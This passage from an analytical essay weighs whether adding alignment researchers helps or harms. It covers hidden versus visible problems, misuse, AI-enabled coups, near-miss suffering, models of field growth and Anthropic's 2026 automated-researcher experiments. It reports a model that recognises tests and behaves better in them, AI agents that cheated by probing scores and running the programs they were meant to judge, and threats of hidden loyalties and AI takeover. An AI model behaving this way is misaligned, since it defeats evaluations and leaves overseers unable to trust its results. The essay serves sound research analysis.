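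Losing even a short delay could do more harm than fixing a minor visible problem does good. At the earlier break-even rate of 1.1 days of lost time per career, losing 11 days cancels out the benefit of ten average researchers. If OpenAI's pause delayed dangerous AI by the full 11 days, a team of ten whose work had made the pause unnecessary could have cancelled out the benefit of their careers, assuming their work did nothing else useful. But preventing escapes is useful in itself, and a pause in one company's training probably delays dangerous AI by less than the length of the pause.

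One company's decisions in one year are limited evidence about what leaders will do with a far more dangerous system. OpenAI could delay GPT-6.1 without losing much because it already had GPT-6 on the market. Leaders might wait much longer if they saw clear signs of a coming catastrophe, or hardly at all if a rival was about to overtake them.

### Visible problems as a step towards hidden ones

Solving a visible problem may be the best way to reach a hidden one. Dai attributes a version of this reply to Christiano, who saw RLHF as a first step towards harder alignment problems.

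In the first example, suppose the extra researchers again cut the time to solve the visible problem from 10 years to 8, but what they learn also cuts the time to solve the hidden problem from 9 years to 7. Leaders then deploy in year 8 with both problems solved, and the work does no harm even if the halt assumption is true. If what they learn cuts the hidden problem's time only to 8.5 years, leaders still deploy half a year before it is solved.

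Dai questions how strongly one problem depends on the other. He would also ask Christiano whether some even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. This is a fair question, but even if such problems exist, researchers may not be able to make progress on them now.

According to the comment about Carlsmith, problems tend to become easier to solve as they become visible, because just before AI becomes dangerous, researchers will be able to demonstrate its worst faults in experiments and test possible solutions. Dai's comparison holds everything else equal, including how easy the problems are. If visible problems are usually easier, people who avoid them give up some of the most productive work available. That work also attracts more researchers, as the commenter accepted, so each additional person may add less.

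### "Good things are good"

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, distrusted the general form of Dai's argument, which is that researchers should not improve something because other people will respond badly to the improvement. Wentworth noted that the standard reply is "good things are good", though he didn't necessarily endorse it.

Dai answered that people make the same kind of argument against capabilities research. A more capable AI also does damage only if somebody deploys it too soon or fails to secure it. Capabilities researchers could also say that everyone wants AI to be both safe and capable, so they should do their part and trust others to do theirs. Wentworth saw a difference, because capabilities researchers directly build something dangerous. Dai replied that some of them only produce theory that others might later use.

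Dai is right that an argument isn't wrong just because it depends on how other people respond. But deploying a system sooner is less unreasonable after researchers fix a fault than after they make it more capable. The fix makes the system safer in one respect, which gives leaders some reason to deploy it sooner, and doing so causes harm only if a hidden danger outweighs that improvement. Added capability gives leaders a commercial reason to deploy the system without making it any safer.

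### Does the work make hidden problems worse?

Wentworth thought the usual ways of making progress on visible problems often make the hidden ones worse. He was not very concerned that this progress would make leaders overconfident. His main example was RLHF. A model trained on human ratings can learn to give wrong answers that look right to raters, and these errors are harder to find.

On this view, the harm doesn't depend on the halt assumption. Suppose leaders deploy in year 10 whatever happens, and a method for solving the visible problem increases the time needed to solve the hidden one from 9 years to 11. The hidden problem is then unsolved at deployment, even though deployment came no sooner.

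If Dai is right, researchers should choose less visible problems, whereas if Wentworth is right, they could keep working on visible ones as long as their methods didn't hide the remaining faults. Improving the monitoring of AI agents might be acceptable on Wentworth's view but not on Dai's, because better monitoring makes leaders more willing to deploy them.

GPT-6.2 may be an example of a problem becoming harder to see. OpenAI found more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than it does elsewhere. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on such tests are bad news, because the tests are becoming more misleading and the challenge is growing. The reported results don't show what caused the change. It may have come from general improvements in capability, in which case it isn't evidence that alignment research made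 the problem harder to see.

### Which problems are hidden, and from whom?

Some readers thought safety researchers were already acting on Dai's idea. One commenter on Dai's post cited a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research. Shlegeris imagined a company about to deploy transformative AI and trying its best to align it. He asked what technical research he could do now to improve the company's plan. The commenter took this as a search for problems that companies don't yet see but will see by the time they deploy.

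If that is right, many supporters and critics of today's alignment research agree that people should work on problems companies are missing. They disagree about which problems those are and whether leaders will notice them in time. Dai thinks most current alignment research addresses visible problems, while various philosophical questions are hidden. Other researchers may think company leaders are still missing many ordinary technical problems.

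The effect of preparing a solution early also depends on how long leaders would wait for one. Suppose they discover a fault a month before release, and solving it would take two years. If they would wait the two years, having a solution ready removes that delay, along with the time it would have given researchers to find other hidden problems. If they would wait only seven weeks, they would release the system with the fault unless a solution was ready, so preparing one is almost entirely beneficial. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 looks more like the second case, which favours Shlegeris's approach.

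Dai holds that alignment work at AI companies is "almost by definition" work on legible problems. In a comment under his list, he makes exceptions for people who can explain why their work is not legible or why it does good anyway, and for those who try to make hidden problems visible to their colleagues. On this view, a newcomer at such a company needs to justify their work on one of these grounds, but that doesn't mean they should refuse the job.

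Working on hidden problems is also risky. The commenter who named the halt assumption pointed out that if leaders deploy regardless and the visible problems really are the most important ones, Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent work to fruitless speculation. The commenter also suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. Another commenter, who had given up a good deal of income to work on obscure problems, asked how anyone can tell which people in that position are doing something worthwhile. This is hard to tell because whatever makes a problem illegible also makes progress on it hard to judge.

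## Could successful alignment make the future worse?

Even if alignment research works and doesn't speed up any AI project or release, some critics would expect it to make the future worse, because people could use obedient systems to kill on a vast scale or seize power. Others worry about research that almost works, since a slightly misaligned system might cause more suffering than one whose goals have nothing to do with people.

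### Dangerous knowledge in many hands

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, assumes that somebody has built artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any intellectual task and can act in the physical world. He finds it plausible that people would lose control of such systems, but he thinks the basic danger is the power they confer, whether people or machines use it.

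He starts from the claim that any deep understanding of nature can serve both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and also to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that anyone could have had only the benefits. Superintelligence would speed up discovery in general, and it might find a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is the broader idea that some technology, whether cheap or expensive, would inevitably ruin us.

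Nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin, but one candidate is mirror bacteria. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Many of the scientists working towards them have publicly abandoned the research. As an everyday comparison, Nielsen uses fire, which one person can start for free. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire.

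Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even perfectly aligned systems would lead to unaligned ones, because hostile governments and criminals would use the same ideas and choose their own safeguards. Companies can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects others to undo that training easily. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose group found that a few hundred dollars of retraining made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Keeping a model secret doesn't solve the problem either, because ideas spread and computing gets cheaper.

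Nielsen also thinks the market already supplies most alignment work, since customers and governments dislike systems that misbehave. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that markets do much worse when a harm takes decades to appear or falls on outsiders, as with asbestos and air pollution. He expects many of the harms from superintelligence to be like this. He compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches safe, but societies limit fire damage with better building materials, fire codes and early detection.

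His view has hardened over time. In 2023 he said he was torn over an "alignment dilemma". He thought practical alignment work might be humanity's only chance of building safe systems, and that it is easier to learn from real systems than from abstract theory. But he also thought the work might hasten an almost certainly bad outcome while improving the odds only a tiny amount. By June 2025 he believed that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he added that he had never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

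Nielsen still regards alignment as necessary, but he compares working on it alone to a swimmer who trains only their arms and eventually gets worse at swimming. He judges projects by whether they make AI companies more powerful or build capacity elsewhere, especially in governance and defence. He recommends work on a slowdown, new institutions for governing technology and defensive technologies. He also wants ways to watch for threats without giving the watchers too much power, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA while they remain encrypted. He admits that nobody has a complete plan, and that this work also increasingly relies on AI, which probably strengthens the companies.

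### Does the danger of misuse make alignment harmful?

Alignment research can improve the future even if superintelligence could be very dangerous in human hands. Suppose there is a 30% chance that superintelligence escapes control and destroys humanity, and a 40% chance that people use it to destroy humanity if it doesn't escape. The chance of a good outcome is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If alignment research lowers the chance of escape to 20%, the chance of a good outcome rises to 48%. The increase would have been 10 points instead of 6 if there were no risk of misuse, so misuse makes the research less beneficial. In this example, the research does harm overall only if it also raises the risk of misuse from 40% to more than 47.5%.

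Nielsen thinks alignment work does harm, again because of the capabilities externality. Speeding up AI capabilities leaves less time for people to build defences. If a researcher's work doesn't speed up capabilities, most of Nielsen's case for harm disappears.

Alignment research could also make the future worse without speeding up AI development. In 2023 Nielsen compared alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. If bombs went off at random, nobody would build them. Likewise, if nobody would build a superintelligence they couldn't control, successful alignment research would create a new danger. In the example, humanity would go from no risk to a 40% risk of misuse, plus whatever risk of escape remained. Such restraint looks unlikely, since companies released systems with known faults in 2026, but those systems were far less dangerous than superintelligence.

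Nielsen's claim about the market also weakens his claim about harm. If companies can always find people to do alignment work, turning down such a job hardly slows them, so taking it usually does little harm, even if the person should perhaps work on governance instead. But a newcomer who joins a theory project with no obvious customer is doing work the market doesn't supply, and an estimate that doesn't distinguish between research agendas has to include such people too.

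Aligned systems could also help with defence. In the example, if they lowered the risk of misuse from 40% to 30%, the chance of a good outcome would rise to 56%. One commenter on Nielsen's essay argued that human institutions and defensive technologies only buy time, whereas an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity permanently. Another commenter suggested training the superintelligence not to develop even marginally dangerous technology. People have sometimes foreseen such dangers early. For example, physicists conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone discovered fission, and a superintelligence should be capable of similar foresight.

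The commenter who hoped for permanent protection accepted that such a system would have to replace existing governments, and regarded one aligned with a single country or company as an existential risk in itself. Nielsen doubts that defence will keep up by default, because society can respond only as fast as its institutions and destruction is easier to start than to stop. He concedes that institutions have coped before. Someone in 5000 BCE, told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, might have expected ruin, yet people developed the rule of law and democracy.

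Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at the Astera Institute, objected that alignment is the main goal if one superintelligence comes to dominate the world, because the future would then depend on its aims. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only part of making superintelligence safe, and that companies will keep paying for alignment work. He thinks this work has probably made such a takeover less likely, but sooner if it does happen.

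Another of his commenters pointed out that people need to know whether they can control superintelligence before choosing a strategy. If they can, companies and countries should coordinate its development, but otherwise a pause looks much better. On this view, failed alignment research could still be useful to the people Nielsen wants to help, provided it failed clearly enough to persuade governments.

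### Who will use the result?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues more generally in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that a technical advance is safe or unsafe only in a particular human environment. For example, an AI that follows its user's intentions will help someone who wants to build a dangerous AI write the code, and a truthful AI will answer that person's questions correctly. Critch says no technical field is sure to help humanity, though many technical researchers want to find one so that they needn't think about corporate ethics or geopolitics.

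Critch isn't arguing against alignment research, or even against everything that shortens timelines. Building AI sooner might be safer if a delay would let companies accumulate so much computing power that a later system could improve very abruptly. Critch advises working out who will receive an idea and what they will do with it, but offers no shortcut for doing so.

This leaves open whether the average effect is positive. Suppose a technique does 4 units of good when a careful developer uses it and 6 units of harm when a reckless one does. If careful developers account for more than 60% of its use, its average effect is positive. An agenda-blind estimate therefore has to average over users as well as research programmes. Critch's argument shows that this average depends on facts about companies and governments that researchers often leave out of their estimates.

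Publishing a demonstration that anyone can remove a model's safeguards may persuade governments to restrict open models. If the method stays secret inside an irresponsible company, it only helps that company remove safeguards. A researcher who keeps every result private also has to trust whoever employs them.

### An army that never refuses

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that even dictators today need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders. Either group can bring a dictator down by refusing. Leaders who could replace both with obedient AI would no longer need their cooperation. Davidson et al. consider AI systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They expect the most likely plotters to be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most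 advanced AI projects, and they think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

They identify three dangers, and alignment research affects each differently:

- *Open loyalty.* Developers could make an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders alone. Better alignment makes this easier, because a system that reliably serves the head of a company does what its developers intend.
- *Secret loyalty.* Somebody could build in a hidden loyalty that is hard to detect. Better alignment might make the loyalty more dependable, but research on finding hidden aims would also help auditors to uncover it.
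- *Exclusive access.* A few officials could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Alignment makes their systems more useful to them but does little to determine who has access.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share advanced systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to oversee those projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Some of these measures need alignment researchers. For example, a rule that an AI must refuse to help with a coup does little unless someone can train the system to refuse even when its owner orders it to help.

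Misaligned AI wouldn't reliably protect anyone from a coup either. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. Poor alignment deters only plotters who recognise that risk, and an ambitious general may not. The commenter added that a successful coup would suggest alignment was working, since the systems had handed power to the plotter.

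Whether this is an improvement depends partly on how bad the dictatorship is. Suppose alignment research lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 10 percentage points, raising the chance of a good future by 6 points and the chance of a lasting dictatorship by 4. Let a good future be worth 100 and an AI takeover 0. The research then does harm only if the dictatorship is worth less than −150, or more than one and a half times as bad as the good future is good. Many people would expect even a cruel dictatorship to be better than extinction. But advanced AI might let a dictatorship last indefinitely, and its ruler might cause suffering on a scale no past tyrant could.

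Sharing AI widely to prevent coups could increase the danger that worries Nielsen. In 2023 he argued that open-source AI might distribute power more fairly in the short term, but that in the long term the problem is too much power, which wider access makes worse. David Krueger describes the same choice in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. If AI systems obey their developers, power becomes extremely concentrated, and if they obey their users, the result may be a little like anarchy, though he allows that people might adapt if the change is smooth enough. Sharing a system with a few independent institutions, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, might limit both dangers, since not everyone would have access.

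### When alignment almost works

The opening calculation of a researcher's impact counted failed alignment as worth zero. In an essay on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik explains why some failures could be much worse. Tomasik calls a failure a near miss if an AI's values are close to human values but wrong in some disastrous way. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has little reason to create creatures that can suffer, except as a by-product, but an AI that has learned most of what people care about might create enormous numbers of them.

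In Tomasik's simplest example, an AI has a perfect numerical measure of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so it tries to create the worst possible world. Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic and notes that engineers could catch such an error with independent checks. But similar mistakes have happened. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign called a fraudulent email "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a meaningless reply would have been harmless. In a slightly more realistic example, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of happiness is a little wrong, so it fills the universe with minds that have severe mental illnesses.

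If nobody did alignment research, near misses would be very unlikely because nobody would be steering AI towards human values. Perfect research would rule them out. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so another researcher increases it before the field reaches that point and reduces it afterwards. Tomasik doesn't claim to know where the field is now. Krueger describes a related "ditch of danger": companies have no reason to deploy a very badly aligned system, but a partly aligned one is useful enough to deploy before anyone can trust it.

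Most people can reasonably answer that the worst near misses are extremely rare, but this may not satisfy someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will, by default, contain a millionth of the suffering it could. A greater than one-in-a-million chance of creating the maximum would then outweigh the benefit of preventing all of that suffering. Tomasik uses this rough calculation to ask whether promoting concern about suffering might backfire, and reaches no firm conclusion.

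With the same numbers, how good alignment research looks depends heavily on a person's values. Suppose a project raises the chance of successful alignment by one percentage point and the chance of the worst near miss by one in ten million. Somebody who thinks the greatest possible happiness is as good as the greatest possible suffering is bad should strongly favor the project, because the expected gain is 100,000 times the expected loss. Somebody who counts only suffering should oppose it, even if successful alignment would prevent all suffering. That would prevent only a millionth of the maximum possible suffering, so raising its chance by one percentage point reduces expected suffering by one 100-millionth of the maximum. The added risk of a near miss increases expected suffering by one ten-millionth of the maximum, which is ten times as much.

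Tomasik isn't sure that near misses would cause more suffering overall than an AI indifferent to people. An indifferent AI might simulate creatures in agony because the simulations were useful, while a near miss might have learned enough from people to avoid the worst of this. A near miss might also misunderstand what makes a creature conscious and create fewer conscious minds than an aligned AI would. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, argues that superintelligent AI could prevent vast suffering as well as cause it, and that people with many different values share an interest in preventing it.

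### Disagreements about facts and values

People could agree on all the effects of a researcher's work and still disagree about whether the work was good. In the table's invented example, a project lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point and raises the chances of three other outcomes. The three people in the right-hand columns agree on these effects but value the outcomes differently.

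| Outcome | Change in chance (points) | Prefers dictatorship to extinction | Considers dictatorship worse than extinction | Counts only suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover and extinction | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good future | +0.60 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Lasting dictatorship | +0.35 | 50 | −100 | −10 |
| Near miss | +0.05 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Expected effect of the project | | +0.725 | +0.20 | −0.085 |

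New evidence could change some of these answers. If the project raised the chance of a good future by only 0.40 points and the chance of dictatorship by 0.55, the person in the middle would oppose it, with an expected effect of −0.20. The person who prefers dictatorship to extinction would still support it. If the project instead lowered the chance of a near miss by 0.05 points and raised the chance of a good future by 0.70, the person who counts only suffering would support it, with an expected effect of +0.015.

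The disputes over Nielsen's argument are mostly about facts, such as how easily others can remove safeguards, whether a recipe for ruin exists and whether AI will help defenders more than attackers. Nobody can test the answers to the most important of these questions before superintelligence exists, but the questions still have true answers. By contrast, nobody can determine by experiment how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering.

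Both kinds of disagreement affect the question of whose values an AI should have. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful systems with society's current flawed values could preserve its moral blind spots or even make them permanent. The harm would depend on which values are mistaken and on the factual question of whether people with aligned AI would keep questioning their values. Preventing alignment wouldn't correct the mistakes, because an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to care about the victims of those mistakes either.

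Tomasik thinks that research on how to avoid near misses would probably achieve more than changing the total amount of ordinary alignment research, so someone who fears near misses needn't try to make the field smaller.

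## How does the number of researchers relate to progress, now that AI systems do research too?

The impact of one more alignment researcher depends on how many there already are and how much faster the field progresses as it grows. Both are uncertain, and no headcount includes the AI systems that now do some alignment research.

### Counting the field

The usual headcounts come from a list of AI safety organisations that a forum writer compiled in 2022 and updated in September 2025. In 2022, the writer estimated that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one) in technical work and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The 2025 estimates were about 600 and 500, the same totals that Hazem used. For each organisation, the writer looked at the team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess.

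The technical figure covers more than alignment research. It includes 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute and 31 at METR, which both mainly evaluate models that others have built. It also misses some people, including company staff who spend only part of their time on safety and, as one reader pointed out, the many academics who work on safety without calling it that. The list counts 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, though another reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40. Some non-technical figures are probably too high. For example, the list counts 25 people at one Cambridge research centre, but a member of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

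A reader noticed that the update had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current total might also need to be 50–100% higher, at about 900–1,200 technical staff. The writer replied that the increases came partly from adding organisations and partly from a change of method. In the old version, each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, while in the new one it has its present staff from the year it was founded. DeepMind is therefore listed with 30 safety researchers from 2010, the year it started. The estimate for the whole field also rises from about 50 people to over 100 in 2016, because several groups founded that year are counted at their 2025 size. Someone who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the field.

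The writer's best-fitting curve shows technical safety staff growing by 21% a year, which is probably an underestimate because the method overestimates staff numbers in the early years. One reader guessed that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year. If the number of safety researchers grows by 21% a year and the number of capabilities researchers by 35%, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers doubles in a little over six years.

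A comparable count for 2026 is hard to find. Growth of 21–26% a year would bring the technical staff to about 730–760, where 26% is the rate at which 300 people become 600 in three years. But an April 2026 review of the job market expected 2,000–2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships during the year. If even a third of them stayed, the field would more than double, so either most fellows leave the field or it is growing much faster than the list indicates.

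### The standard model

Newton worked out the law of gravitation more or less alone, while the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, so a headcount by itself is a poor guide to progress. Economists often relate the two with a power law:

R = cN^λ

Here R is the rate of progress, N is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The model comes from work on economic growth. Earlier theories implied that an economy with more researchers would keep growing faster. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) showed that industrialised economies had not behaved that way, and proposed a modified theory that fitted the evidence.

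The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, such as when researchers race towards the same result. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. A lower λ means that more of their work is duplicated, so progress speeds up by less. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 41%, since 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41.

The average researcher contributes R/N, which is cN^(λ−1). The next researcher contributes the slope of the curve, λcN^(λ−1), which is λ times the average.

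| λ | Gain in speed from doubling the field | Next person's contribution, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 20% |

Economists disagree about the right value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 to estimate how much AI researchers would speed up technological progress. Published estimates for whole economies average about 0.2, though they tend to be higher when economists measure research effort by the number of people. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses 0.5 for the effect of computing power on capabilities research, so quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of that research. None of these figures is specific to alignment researchers.

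Whether the next researcher does more good than harm can depend on λ. If each researcher's side effects do 30% as much harm as the average researcher does good, the next one does net good only if λ is above 0.3. With λ = 0.75, they add a net 45% of an average researcher's contribution, and with λ = 0.2, they do net harm equal to 10% of it. In the earlier illustration, λ is about 0.29 at a field size of 1,000.

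### When ideas get harder to find

Output per researcher can also fall because the easy discoveries have already been made. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort was rising across a range of industries, products and firms while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) cites a halving of research productivity every 13 years for the economy as a whole.

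Growth models separate this effect from crowding by adding a term for the level of technology already reached, A:

growth rate of A = cN^λ × A^(−β)

The larger β is, the more each advance makes the next one harder. For chips, the growth rate stayed roughly the same while the number of researchers, N, rose by a factor of 18. If λ is 1, no effort was lost to crowding and improvement became 18 times harder. If λ is 0.5, the 18-fold increase in researchers produced only about 4.2 times as much useful effort, so improvement became 4.2 times harder and crowding accounts for the other factor of 4.2. Both values of λ fit the data, so we can't infer λ from the fall in productivity alone.

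If crowding is the problem, a new recruit adds little because others are already doing similar work. If ideas are getting harder to find instead, the recruit can still add a full share of today's progress, but some of that progress will come from solving easy problems that later researchers would soon have solved anyway.

Researchers have proposed other explanations for declining research productivity, including the growing amount a newcomer must learn before contributing and the hierarchies that run many fields. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* notes that the effect of hierarchy has not been studied enough. If hierarchy contributes to the decline, a young field could avoid some of it by organising itself differently. Alignment might even get easier for a while, as researchers get better tools and more realistic AI systems to study.

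### Why nobody can measure λ for alignment

Alignment research has no agreed measure of progress comparable to counting components in chip design, and Anthropic calls measuring its success "enormously challenging". The number of papers only shows how much researchers publish. Ren and colleagues found that benchmark scores often rise when models become more capable, so higher scores may not reflect advances in alignment. Experts who doubt that current methods will work on superhuman systems may count almost none of the published results as progress.

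Estimating λ requires knowing the rate of progress at two different sizes of field. The number of technical staff doubled from 300 to 600 between 2022 and 2025. If progress became 41% faster over that period, λ would be 0.5, and if it became 10% faster, λ would be 0.14. If there was no progress at either date, λ can't be calculated.

The headcounts are uncertain too. If the field already had 450 people in 2022, it grew by only a third to produce the 41% gain. That would put λ at 1.2, meaning each new person adds more than the average. Much else changed in those three years, including the models people studied and the software they used, so even a perfect measure of progress wouldn't show how much of the gain came from having more people.

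Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic report, that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. This impression suggests a fairly high λ, at least at one well-funded company. The abundance of directions is less encouraging if, as Soares believes, most of them contribute little to the hard part of the problem.

### Do alignment researchers stack?

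Soares has argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack if quadrupling a team of highly skilled people lets it finish in roughly a quarter of the time. He had tried several ways to shorten the work by getting people who could each lead research to lead it in the same direction, but none had succeeded.

He illustrated the difficulty with a model he called crude, in which every visionary in alignment has a different idea that would work, but only after 30 years of study. If dangerous AI is 20 years away, they all fail, whether there are ten of them or a thousand. The argument resembles his earlier one about research that takes 25 years of serial time, but here the obstacle is that the leading people can't work on one another's ideas. In the standard model's terms, λ is close to zero for anyone who would start a new programme.

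One commenter thought Soares should never have expected otherwise, since nobody believes that a million people could build a nuclear power station a thousand times faster than 1,000 people could. Software managers have a saying, Brooks's law, that adding people to a late project makes it later. On this view, the failed attempts are weak evidence about alignment, because brilliant researchers are often poor managers, and even gifted managers fail many times before they build a successful team. The commenter wanted a thousand independent ideas, each with a hundred small teams that would merge only if they could see how merging would save time. By the 2025 count, the field has fewer than a thousand technical staff, so it could not assign even one person to each idea.

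Others rejected the assumption that every vision needs 30 years. If some would succeed much sooner, a field can gain by trying more of them, even if adding people to a vision doesn't speed it up. If each vision independently had a 2% chance of solving alignment within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64% with fifty visions and 87% with a hundred. A 51st vision would add 0.7 percentage points, and a 101st would add 0.3. In Soares's model, neither would add anything within ten years, because every vision takes 30.

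Another reply was that a vision can help without fully succeeding. Any rigorous approach might improve the odds a little if an AI company used it, so researchers should strengthen the existing approaches and persuade companies to adopt them. If that is right, the next person can be useful without a new vision, but their impact depends heavily on whether companies adopt their work.

### Many small results and a few large ones

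The case for spreading out is stronger if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. A common example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a result is worth more than x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest possible value and α determines how rare the large values are. A lower α means more extreme successes. If α is 2, a result worth at least 10m has a one in 100 chance, and one worth at least 100m has a one in 10,000 chance.

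In a sample of n results, the best one will be somewhere near the value that we expect only one result to exceed. Setting n(m/x)^α equal to 1 gives x = m × n^(1/α). A full calculation multiplies this by a constant but leaves the exponent the same, so for any α above 1 the expected best result grows approximately as n to the power 1/α. (If α is 1 or less, the average of the distribution is infinite and there is no expected best result to calculate.)

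| α | Growth of the expected best result | Gain from doubling the number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | n^0.91 | 88% |
| 1.5 | n^0.67 | 59% |
| 2 | n^0.5 | 41% |
| 3 | n^0.33 | 26% |

If only the best result matters, 1/α plays the same role as λ. A commenter on Soares's argument simulated heavy-tailed results and found that the expected best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which would require an α close to 1. If results are normally distributed instead, the best of 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 2,000 about 3.4, so another thousand people would hardly improve the best result.

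This argument holds only if the attempts are independent. If newcomers mostly extend existing programmes, or if all the programmes share a mistaken assumption, 600 people may amount to a few dozen independent attempts. Each attempt also has to finish in time, as the commenter accepted.

Harm may have a heavy tail too. The field can pick out its best result and ignore its failures, but it can't undo a discovery that accelerates capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that with n programmes the best result is worth 10n^(1/2) units and the most harmful one does 2n^(2/3) units of damage. The benefit exceeds the damage until there are about 15,600 programmes, but from about 2,800 onwards each new programme adds more damage than benefit. Nobody has measured either exponent, and if they were swapped, the ratio of benefit to damage would keep rising as the field grew.

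### AI agents as alignment researchers

Anthropic published two experiments in 2026 in which teams of AI agents did alignment research with little human help. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the April experiment. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people may someday have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

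The agents had developed their methods on judgements of chat responses. When Anthropic tried the best method on other tasks, it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. Another method worked on mathematics but made programming worse. Anthropic also used its production training system to try one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, and found no statistically significant improvement. Wen and colleagues suspect that their implementation of the idea was too simple, and add that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

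The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers found these cases and disqualified them.

Experimenters can rerun a group of agents with different instructions to see how much they duplicate one another's work, which nobody can do with the human field. When all nine agents started without separate directions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas, and their final score was almost three times the human one. Giving them vague but different starting points produced the score of 0.97. On this problem, at least, crowding lowered the score substantially, and a little coordination removed much of the crowding.

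*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the August experiment, in which agents tried to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions. A monitor rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour, and a separate check excluded any that significantly damaged general ability.

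The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

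Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test an idea, learn from the result and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours them by chance alone. Their advantage depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human proposals closed 20% on average, but Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

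Even so, agents cost much less per idea. Five agents running for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the computers that trained the models, and they produce and test about 150 ideas. A person paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for the eight hours it takes to produce one idea.

The agents didn't seem to need people to tell them where to start, either. Chen and colleagues gave them a human idea to develop in 30 runs, which did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help, unlike in the April experiment. Perhaps the published literature already pointed to good solutions for these familiar faults. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique.

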